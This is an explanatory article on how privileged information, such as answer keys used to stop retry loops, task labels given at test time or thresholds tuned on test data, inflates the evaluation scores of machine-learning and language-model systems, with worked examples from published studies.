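# Privileged information at evaluation time and inflated claims of AI reliability

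## What counts as information the real system would not have

Developers estimate how reliable an AI system will be by running it on test items whose correct answers they already know. People usually supply these answers, called the ground truth, by labelling each item. The score measures how well the system's outputs match the ground truth, and buyers and regulators treat it as a forecast of how the system will perform in use. The forecast goes wrong if the system had information during the test that it will not have in use.

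Suppose a team tests a spam filter on ten-year-old emails, and one of the filter's inputs is whether a court later convicted the sender of fraud. The filter scores very well. But that input would be missing for an email that arrived this morning, because no court has heard the case yet. The score is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure how well the filter would work on new email.

The conviction column is privileged information, meaning information that a system gets in a test but would not have in the use claimed for it. A score that depends on such information is an oracle score. *Are We Measuring Anticipation?* (Mohammadi and Rowlands, 2026) gives a stricter definition for software that watches a person do a task, such as cooking, and predicts the next action. It defines an input as privileged when the system's ordinary inputs do not directly contain it at prediction time, the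 evaluators took it from annotation or another source that the claimed system lacks, and a system without that source would have to estimate it from what it observes.

Whether an input is privileged depends on the claim being made about the system, so it can't be judged until someone has written down what the system is for. For example, a list of the actions completed so far is privileged for a system that has only a camera, because that system would have to work out from the pictures that someone cracked an egg and then reached for the salt. The same list is an ordinary input for a machine that logs each of its own steps, and testing that machine with a perfect copy is fair if its log really is that reliable.

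The third condition also makes the problem measurable. If a real system would have to estimate the missing fact, it needs a method for doing so, called a recovery procedure. The spam team could train a second model to guess from a message's text whether its sender is a fraudster. The privileged-information gap is then the oracle score minus the score of a matched system that relies on that guess. The gap shrinks as the recovery procedure improves, so a clumsy procedure makes it look large. Mohammadi and Rowlands measured gaps from about zero to 32 percentage points across five video settings.

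### Existing in time, and existing without an annotator

For most inputs, information is privileged if it did not exist when the system had to make its prediction, or if the system would need an annotator to supply it.

The conviction column fails on timing. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from course-software logs, states the timing rule formally. Each record r has a timestamp τ(r), and an input is clean at a cutoff t only if the analyst can compute it entirely from records with τ(r) ≤ t. The analyst also has to discard the later records before computing any averages or joining any tables. If a row dated week three includes an average mark for the whole term, it contains information from later weeks despite its early date.

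An input can satisfy that rule and still be privileged. A human annotator's list of the cooking steps in the first five minutes of a video contains nothing from minute six, but no camera would supply that list. *Data Leakage*, a page of DataEval's software documentation, gives an example from military imagery, where an operator's display burns aiming marks and target cues into the recorded frames. The marks are present at capture, but they tend to appear after a person has found the target. A model can learn to find the marks instead of the target, and it will then fail on footage from a camera without that display.

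### Precision, recall and a threshold

Most classifiers and detectors give each item a score, here a degree of suspicion between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows an invented spam filter's results at three thresholds on 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam.

| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed | Genuine mail flagged | Genuine mail passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
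|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 895 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 190 | 710 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right (80 of 120 in the middle row), and recall is the share of spam that the filter catches (80 of 100). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two. In the bottom row, F1 is 0.49, while the plain average is 0.64.

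AUROC is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a higher number than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ordering. Interpolating between the three rows gives this filter an AUROC of about 0.94. Picking a convenient threshold cannot raise AUROC, because it depends only on the ordering, but including a conviction column among the inputs would easily raise it.

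### Where the information gets in

The most obvious place for information the real system would not have is the model's input, and most writing on the subject focuses on it. Such information can also enter an evaluation in three other places, even when the input contains none of it.

Privileged information can also enter through the decision to stop retrying or to select an answer. For example, a test script might compare a language model's answer with the answer key and make the model try again if it is wrong, or the model might write ten answers and the script might keep whichever one matches the key. A user with a real question has no key. Whether the retries are fair depends on the claimed use. A programmer whose project comes with automatic tests can use the results to decide when to try again, so retries are fair in that case.

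Choosing a threshold on the test set also uses information the real system would not have. If the spam team looks at the table and reports the middle row, it has used the labels of the test messages to find the best threshold. In real use, it would have to set the threshold beforehand on other mail, and if it had chosen 0.3, its F1 would have been 0.49. The same problem arises when a team uses test scores to choose a model version, a prompt or when to stop training.

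The last stage is scoring. Scoring always requires the ground truth, so using labels here is not a fault in itself. It becomes one when the labels change the output credited to the system. Suppose the scoring script credits the filter with a whole spam campaign once it has flagged one message from it, and uses the labels to find the rest. If the 20 missed messages in the middle row all belong to such campaigns, recall rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.83, although the filter is unchanged and the 20 messages would still reach a user's inbox.

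An end-to-end test, in which the system does every step itself from raw input to final action, prevents privileged information from entering through the input or the stopping decision. It can still enter if someone tunes a threshold on the test labels or corrects the outputs afterwards.

### Test items seen in training

Privileged information at evaluation time is a different fault from contamination, the more familiar complaint that a model's training data included the test items. *DCR* (2025), a method for measuring contamination in language models, also counts milder forms, in which the training data contained facts about the benchmark but not the items themselves. In its example, the training data stated that about 70% of the sentences in an Arabic sentiment dataset are neutral, so the model leans towards "neutral" when it recognises the dataset.

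Testers can distinguish memorisation from privileged input by writing new questions. What the model memorised from the old questions no longer helps it, but a privileged input still does, because the testers attach it to the new questions too. A developer can therefore keep a test set completely secret and still publish an oracle score, which depends on information the real system would not have.

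### Extra information in training only

Machine-learning researchers have long used "privileged information" to describe a legitimate technique, which causes some confusion. Vapnik and Vashist proposed learning using privileged information in 2009. The learner gets extra facts about each training example, but the finished model has to work without them. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, mention biopsy results that help train an image classifier for patients who will never have a biopsy.

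The original method, SVM+, shows how this can work. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. Each training example i has a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it violates the margin, so a large slack marks a hard or unreliable example. SVM+ computes the slacks from the privileged facts xᵢ* instead of leaving them free, as ξᵢ = ⟨w*, φ*(xᵢ*)⟩ + b*, where φ* turns those facts into numerical features and the learner fits the weights w* and the constant b*. The learner thus uses the privileged facts to determine which examples to rely on less. Only training examples have slacks, so at test time the model needs only the ordinary inputs. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) describes another approach, training a model to predict the privileged facts from the ordinary inputs. This is a recovery procedure,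 and it can work whenever the ordinary inputs contain enough information to learn those facts.

Whether the benefit survives once the information is gone is an open research question. Bokov and colleagues distinguish the potential benefit from its realisation. The potential is the expected error of a model that never has the information minus the expected error of one that always has it. The realisation is how much of that difference remains after the informed model is converted to run without the information. A large potential does not guarantee a benefit, because a bad conversion can discard everything the model learned. They derive a quantity, computable from the training data, that should indicate the potential. It correlated closely with the real gain (0.91) in a test with two overlapping clusters and eight observations per dataset, where the extra information was the cluster each point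 came from. The experiments use toy problems, and the paper's guarantees do not strictly cover the error measure used in them.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an unusually clean measurement of how much extra information helps a language model while it is available. Starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong, a "teacher" given a reference solution reached the right answer in 77% of cases, against 37% for a "student" without one. With an unrelated reference the figure was 32%, so the gain came from the reference's content. Training the student to imitate the teacher cannot fully close such a gap, because the student has no access to the teacher's reference. At best, it can match the teacher's average behaviour over all the references that might have gone with the question.

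A model trained to match a better-informed one can learn its manner without its knowledge. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to match an informed copy of itself and picked up the copy's confident, decisive style but not the facts that had justified it. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), student models that saw only the question still referred to "the given solution".

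Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, jointly trained informed and uninformed versions of one model, with a stronger model's actions as the extra information. When tested without those actions on held-out customer-service and travel-planning tasks, their models beat the usual method, even when that method also had the stronger model's written reasoning. Their method worked best when the extra information was useful but did not move the informed version's behaviour too far from the uninformed version's. By contrast, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, found that leading methods for ordinary supervised prediction failed to transfer any knowledge from the extra information, and that gains in earlier papers may have had other causes. The two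 groups tested different methods on different tasks, so both can be right.

None of this makes the score much less trustworthy, because these researchers remove the extra information before the test. If the transfer fails, the failure shows up as a low score.

### Leakage

The wider literature calls this problem leakage, meaning any route by which information unavailable in real use enters training or testing and raises the score. In *Medical Data Mining* (2009), Rosset, Perlich and colleagues describe winning two 2008 competitions partly by exploiting leaks. In one, on breast cancer, patients' identification numbers predicted the disease, probably because the organisers had merged data from different sources. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had malignant findings, compared with between 1% and 2% in the two higher ranges.

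The two questions above don't rule out the patient number in that case, because it exists at prediction time and no annotator has to supply it. But its link to the disease came from how the dataset was assembled, and a real clinic would not have that link. Leakage is therefore a broader category than privileged information, since an input can be available and unprivileged but still misleading.

In the other competition, on hospital-acquired pneumonia, the organisers had deleted the diagnosis codes that contestants were supposed to predict, but the deletions left recognisable blanks. Rosset and colleagues estimated that the blanks alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, which would have taken second place, since the runner-up's complete entry scored 0.83. A trivial method like this, given only the suspect information and none of the real evidence, is called a blind baseline.

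Three years later, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) generalised the idea in *Leakage in data mining*. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the modeller, where what counts as legitimate depends on an explicitly stated modelling goal. Mohammadi and Rowlands likewise insist that it depends on use.

The most cited account now is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which distinguishes eight types of leakage. Four are failures to keep training and test data apart, such as duplicates that appear in both. Three involve a test set that does not represent the cases the claim is about. The last is the use of illegitimate features, and their example is a model that predicted high blood pressure with blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. A new patient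 has no such prescription yet, and if the record already shows one, the prediction is trivial. They do not subdivide this type, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field.

Their survey found 22 papers documenting leakage across 17 fields and affecting 294 studies, which they regard as a lower bound. The running list on the project's Princeton University page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies at its last update in May 2024. These totals cover every type of leakage. Only seven of the 41 entries list illegitimate features, in medicine, radiology, computer security, energy, political science and law, so the total of 648 is weak evidence of how common privileged inputs are.

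The taxonomy also covers some ways that privileged information enters an evaluation better than others. Its category of illegitimate features covers the model's input, and its rules on separating training from test data cover a threshold tuned on test labels. None of the eight types describes using an answer key to decide when a system should stop, or to correct its alarms before they are counted. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for scientists who fit predictive models to tables of data, and those models rarely retry an answer.

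## Language models that retried until the answer key said stop

Two methods from 2023 had language models correct their own answers, and both used the answer key to decide when to stop. In each, the model answers a question, looks for problems with its answer, and answers again. The cycle can repeat, so each method needs a rule for deciding whether the latest answer is good enough to keep.

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, called their version RCI, for "recursively criticizes and improves". They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, allowing at most two cycles and ending the loop as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Scores rose on all eight sets, including from 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Kim and colleagues disclosed the stopping rule and reported results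 without it in an appendix. Without the rule, the loop did worse than the model's first answers on seven of the eight sets, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 72.8%.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a note after each failed attempt about what had gone wrong, and gave it the notes on the next try. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a script compared each answer with the key and marked it right or wrong. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The model never saw the correct answer, but it retried only when the script marked its answer wrong. The notes seem to have helped, because models that retried the failed questions without them solved none.

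### Why a loop that stops on the label cannot lower the score

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net effect of one revision as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a script checks the key first and leaves right answers alone, the harm rate is zero. The change then can't be negative, however poor the model is at judging its own work.

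In Zhang's counts, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no questions correctly at the first attempt. Revision corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. If a script had used the answer key to keep the right answers unchanged, the same revisions would have raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

### The same loop without the label

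In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key. They mostly kept the original prompts and allowed two rounds of correction. In one condition, correction stopped once the answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each, and both models answered the 100 HotpotQA questions. The last column below shows the privileged-information gap after two rounds, with the model's own review as the recovery procedure.

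| Model and test | First answer (%) | With label (%) | No label, round 1 (%) | No label, round 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
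| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 16.0 |

Scores rose in every test that used the label and in no others. Some of the differences are small, such as on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-4 answered five fewer questions correctly after the first round. The 47.9-point gap is also partly due to a bad recovery procedure. A developer who saw those results would keep the first answers, which scored 13.9 points below the oracle score.

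GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options are often plausible enough that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. They also tried three feedback prompts on each of two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Accuracy fell every time on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, by at least half a percentage point, or one question in 200.

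### What random guessing scores with the same key

The first version of the paper also contained a baseline that Huang and colleagues dropped from the final one. The baseline kept GPT-3.5's first answers to CommonSenseQA and the script that stopped when the answer was right, but replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the options not yet tried.

Each question has five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. The first guess repairs a quarter of the wrong answers. The second guess has three options left and repairs a third of the remaining errors, which is another quarter of the original number. Two guesses therefore repair half of the 24.2% that were wrong:

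75.8 + 24.2 ÷ 2 = 87.9%

GPT-3.5 with its critiques scored 89.7%, less than two points better. For GPT-4, the guesser reaches 91.0%, well above the model's own 85.5%, probably because GPT-4 tended to keep its first answer. With four guesses, the score is 100% for any model.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the guesser never repeats an option and a model can. It also doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options to choose from. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers there, which guessing could not do. So the oracle score on GSM8K does measure a real ability, which is how often the model can reach the right answer in three attempts if someone else tells it when to stop.

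### Drawing many answers and counting any success

A system can also draw k answers independently instead of revising one. Researchers often report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the k answers is right. For a question that the model gets right with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has a 0.1 probability of being correct, pass@10 is 65% and pass@50 is over 99%. Pass@k is the score of a system that keeps sampling until an answer matches the key, up to k times. It is a fair measure of whether a correct answer appears among the samples, but a user needs one answer, and without the key some other method has to select it.

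The simplest method is to return the most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why this stalls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of draws grows, pass@k approaches 100%, while the vote settles ever more firmly on the wrong answer. Over a whole test, voting levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They measured both quantities on published records of repeated sampling:

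| Model and test | Draws per question | Single attempt right (%) | Right answer present (%) | Vote picks it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 88 | 45 |

Voting raised a tiny model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 27% to 45%. But pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers was correct, was nearly double that, and voting barely improved after 64 answers. These are old models, and the gap between pass@256 and voting was only three points for the largest of them.

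Any retry method should also beat a majority vote over the same number of responses. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K, the debate scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

A trained checker can do better than a vote, depending on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports tests with 32 answers per question, using only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, so pass@32 is 100% by construction. Voting picked a right answer about 75% of the time on both GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle. The checker raised that to 97% on Countdown but only to 76.5% on GSM8K, a gain within the noise.

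Even a good checker puts a limit on what sampling can achieve, because it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the mathematics. Let the checker accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each draw is then "accepted and right" with probability a = τp and "accepted" with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits the first answer that the checker accepts, its chance of success after N draws is

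(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose a model answers correctly on 10% of draws (p = 0.1), and a fairly strict checker accepts 90% of correct answers (τ = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). With up to five draws, the system succeeds 34% of the time, not far below the pass@5 of 41%. With more draws, its success rate levels off at 67%, the share of accepted answers that are correct (a ÷ s), while pass@k approaches 100%. The oracle score is therefore most misleading when the number of draws is large.

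Like a revision, a checker that overrules a majority vote can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models drafted multi-step workflows and a checker chose among the leading candidates. The checker corrected 90 wrong majority choices but overturned 175 right ones.

### Tests that a programmer has, and tests that only the grader has

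Programming is the main exception, because a programmer can often run a project's own tests after each attempt. But the hidden tests that grade a benchmark are the answer key, so a loop that stops when they pass produces an oracle score.

Shinn and colleagues wrote that methods relying on the ground-truth tests could not claim pass@1, the score for a single submission. Their coding agent therefore wrote its own tests, at most six per problem, and stopped when those passed. This makes their programming scores fair, but the HotpotQA scores in the same paper are not.

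Self-written tests are a recovery procedure whose success varied with the benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the loop raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues trace the difference to bad tests. Among programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and the agent submitted them without trying again. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full method. With the written reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program already worked and kept editing it.

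Formal proof is an even better case because a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, does not rely on a handful of examples as a test suite does. A system that generates a thousand candidate proofs and submits one that the assistant accepts can achieve its pass@1,000 score in actual use, provided that the formal statement captures the intended theorem.

### What later work found

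Later results without labels are more mixed than those of Huang and colleagues, so the "yet" in their title was sensible. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) allowed no external feedback and found that reflection helped on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but hurt on HotpotQA. It helped most where first answers were least likely to be right, as Zhang's formula predicts. In Zhang's survey of 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

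Whether self-correction helps seems to depend largely on whether the model can check its answer using only the question. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several tasks. One was SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT rose from 75.6% to 93.6% with self-correction, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, Haiku's accuracy fell slightly, from 35.0% to 34.5%.

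Their counts also show that an answer key would still inflate scores for models much newer than GPT-3.5. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. If a script had used the answer key to keep right answers from being revised, the same outputs would have scored 44.7%.

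*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results overall on its benchmark, CorrectBench, but less so for the two methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion. Averaged over several models, RCI raised scores on three tests and lowered them on four. Reflexion lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without external tools and gained 3.4 with tools such as search. The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where one method added 22 points. Those gains call for some caution because the average starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give with GPQA's usual four options. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that a weak first prompt can make correction look effective. When they reran a published correction method on a sentence-writing task, it raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, the score started at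 81.8% and correction lowered it to 75.1%.

On medical questions, self-correction had small, mixed effects. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed its reasoning up to ten times and stopped when it reported being satisfied. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions (MedQA), but fell from 91.4% to 90.6% on Spanish specialist exams (HeadQA), a difference of two questions out of 244, and from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA). On each test, GPT-4o accepted its first answer without revision in over 85% of cases, so the loop had little chance to change the results. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may behave differently.

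One explanation for such weak results is that a request to reconsider adds no information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that on questions with objective answers, a model's revision was much like a fresh attempt. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) points to training as the cause instead. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from someone else. Forcing the models to continue with a word that signals a correction cut this failure rate by 89%, so they largely had the ability but did not use it.

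Some developers have tried to build a substitute for the answer key. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether to revise the first answer, based on features such as the model's confidence. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. On the causal test, another model scored 56.1% with the classifier but would have scored 83.7% by revising every answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records are not enough to confirm for every case that the test data stayed separate from the data used to set the classifier's threshold.

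The more common approach now is to train the model itself to check and revise its work before giving a final answer. If answer keys are used only in this training, the final score is not an oracle score. Tie and colleagues found that a further correction loop added little to DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, though another, QWQ, still improved on most tests. Revision can also lower an accurate model's score, because few of its answers need correcting and many could be made wrong. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model trained for reasoning, started with 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K answers right. Its revisions corrected 27% of the wrong answers and made only 2.5% of the right ones wrong, but it still ended with four fewer right answers. About half of its first attempts had hit the length limit before the reasoning was finished, so the result might differ without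 the limit.

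## Models handed a fact they were supposed to work out

The retry loops in the last section depended on the answer key. A test can also inflate a score without revealing answers, by giving the system a fact it was supposed to work out. Researchers have measured this closely in continual learning, where the fact is which task a test item belongs to, and in video prediction, where it is what has happened in the video so far.

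### Being told which task it is

In continual learning, a neural network learns several tasks one after another and cannot go back to the data from earlier ones. For example, a hospital might have to delete patient records once a network has trained on them. Ordinary networks do badly here because training on a new task overwrites much of what they learned from earlier tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have published many methods that they say prevent it.

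A common toy test is Split MNIST, which uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The testers then show it digits from all five pairs.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) describes three ways to test a network that has learned digits one pair at a time. In task-incremental learning, the testers tell the network which pair the digit comes from, so it only has to choose between two. In domain-incremental learning, they don't name the pair, but the network only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, that is, whether it is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network has to name the digit, so it must also work out which pair the digit belongs to.

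One of the methods they tested was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages the network from changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. While the network trains on task K, EWC adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = λ × Σₖ Σᵢ ½ Fᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ̂ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its value at the end of an earlier task k, Fᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ estimates how important the weight was for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares EWC with a network that has no protection against forgetting, a network trained on all the digits together, and generative replay, which mixes imitation examples of earlier digits into later training.

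| What the network must do | Guessing (%) | No protection (%) | EWC (%) | Generative replay (%) | All digits together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, pair given | 50 | 87.19 | 98.64 | 99.50 | 99.66 |
| Say first or second of its pair, pair not given | 50 | 59.21 | 63.95 | 95.72 | 98.42 |
| Name the digit, pair not given | 10 | 19.90 | 20.01 | 90.79 | 97.94 |

EWC scores almost perfectly when the network is given the pair, but does no better than no protection at all when the network has to identify the digit unaided. A network that classifies only the last two digits it learned correctly scores about 20%, because those digits make up about a fifth of the test images. The journal version, *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), reports similar results of 99.06%, 63.03% and 20.64%.

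The added difficulty of naming one of ten digits, rather than choosing between two, can't explain much of EWC's 79-point fall, because the network trained on all the digits together lost less than two points. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that methods like EWC fail because they only preserve what the network learned within each task. For example, a network that learns to tell 0 from 1, keeps that ability, and then learns to tell 2 from 3 has never had to tell 1 from 2.

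Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, had already objected to telling the model which task it faces. They give the example of a network that has learned the first four pairs of digits and now sees a 1. If it must choose among all the digits it has learned, it may answer 7, which it learned more recently. If the testers rule out everything except 0 and 1, it can answer correctly even though it would have failed in use.

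They also isolated the effect of the label at test time. They trained networks exactly as in the hard version of Split MNIST, where all ten outputs compete, and blanked the eight outputs outside the correct pair only during the test. Every method then succeeded, including EWC and a related method that had completely forgotten the old digits in the hard version. The same happened with a set of clothing images. The label therefore hid the difference between methods that work without it and methods that don't. This can be worse than inflating every score equally, because a developer choosing between methods would have no reason to avoid the ones that need the label.

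Telling a model which task it faces is fair if the real system will also know. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning several musical instruments, where the player can always tell which one to play. But a developer could then train a separate network for each task, and nothing would be forgotten. When the researchers divided the same total number of weights among separate small networks, the networks scored 99.57% on Split MNIST, compared with 99.06% for EWC. Most of the other continual-learning methods they tested also scored lower than the separate networks. They conclude that researchers should keep the task-incremental test but compare results with this stronger baseline. Farquhar and Gal also accept such tests if researchers state prominently that they told the model the task.

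### How current methods guess the task

Newer methods often start from a large pre-trained model and add a small component for each task, so they have to decide which component to use. *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares existing methods with and without the true task label. With the label, accuracy stayed nearly flat as the number of tasks grew. Without it, the methods increasingly chose classes from the wrong task, and overall accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues conclude that identifying the task is now a major bottleneck.

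One of their supporting figures is weaker than it looks. On a test with 200 image classes split into 40 tasks, a method called CL-LoRA chose a class from the right task 73.62% of the time and the exact class 73.49% of the time, so almost every error involved the wrong task. But each task has only five classes, so a wrong answer picked at random would also come from the wrong task about 98% of the time. The flat accuracy curve is better evidence, although knowing the task also makes the question easier by leaving fewer possible answers.

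Several methods for recovering the task label are simple. In *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026), a model computes class probabilities separately for each task and picks the task on which it is most confident. *iGSP* (2026) compares the test input with stored summaries of each task and uses the original model if none is close. *Continual Video-MLLM Adaptation over Evolving Domains* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to choose among components trained on ten sets of questions about videos.

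A recovery procedure can itself rely on a fact that won't be available in real use. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for language models, averages its guesses over several prompts from the same test task. That works if a customer sends a batch of similar requests. But when a public chatbot receives unrelated requests from many people, nothing would indicate which prompts belong together.

Testers also choose where one task ends and the next begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a small network to imitate another network whose behaviour changed gradually, and divided the same gradual change into different numbers of tasks. With the total amount of training held constant, dividing the change into more tasks altered which parts the network forgot. A score that depends on supplied task labels therefore depends partly on how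 the testers divided the tasks.

### Settings chosen on the test domain

Choosing a model's settings by its test score raises the same problem as choosing a threshold that way. The problem recurs in domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on, say, photographs and cartoons and test it on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and compared ways of choosing the best. Choosing with labelled data from the test domain instead of the training domains raised the average accuracy of ordinary training over seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for patterns that hold in every training domain, rose from 66.0% to 69.2%, overtaking ordinary training. Most of its gain came from Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colours are a misleading clue, where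 its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, and ask researchers who use it to say so and to limit access to the test domain. Practice still varies. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) excludes test-domain data from every choice of settings. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from motion sensors, relies mainly on training-domain data but also uses test-domain selection, with a warning that the results may be optimistic. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several unseen domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit them all.

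### Predicting the next step in a cooking video

Mohammadi and Rowlands carried out the most detailed of these studies, on software that predicts a cook's next action from video. Knowing what the cook has already done helps the software. Researchers can supply that history from human annotations or have a second model, called a recogniser, work it out from the video. Earlier researchers had compared the two, and Mohammadi and Rowlands do not claim to be the first to find that annotated histories give better scores. They contribute a way to measure the difference and test rival explanations for it.

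Here the privileged-information gap for a recovery procedure R is

Δ(R) = accuracy with the true history − accuracy with the history recovered by R

They compute this difference for each of a dataset's official splits into training and test videos, then average the results. The models being compared have the same design, training videos and amount of training, but each trains on the kind of history it will receive in the test.

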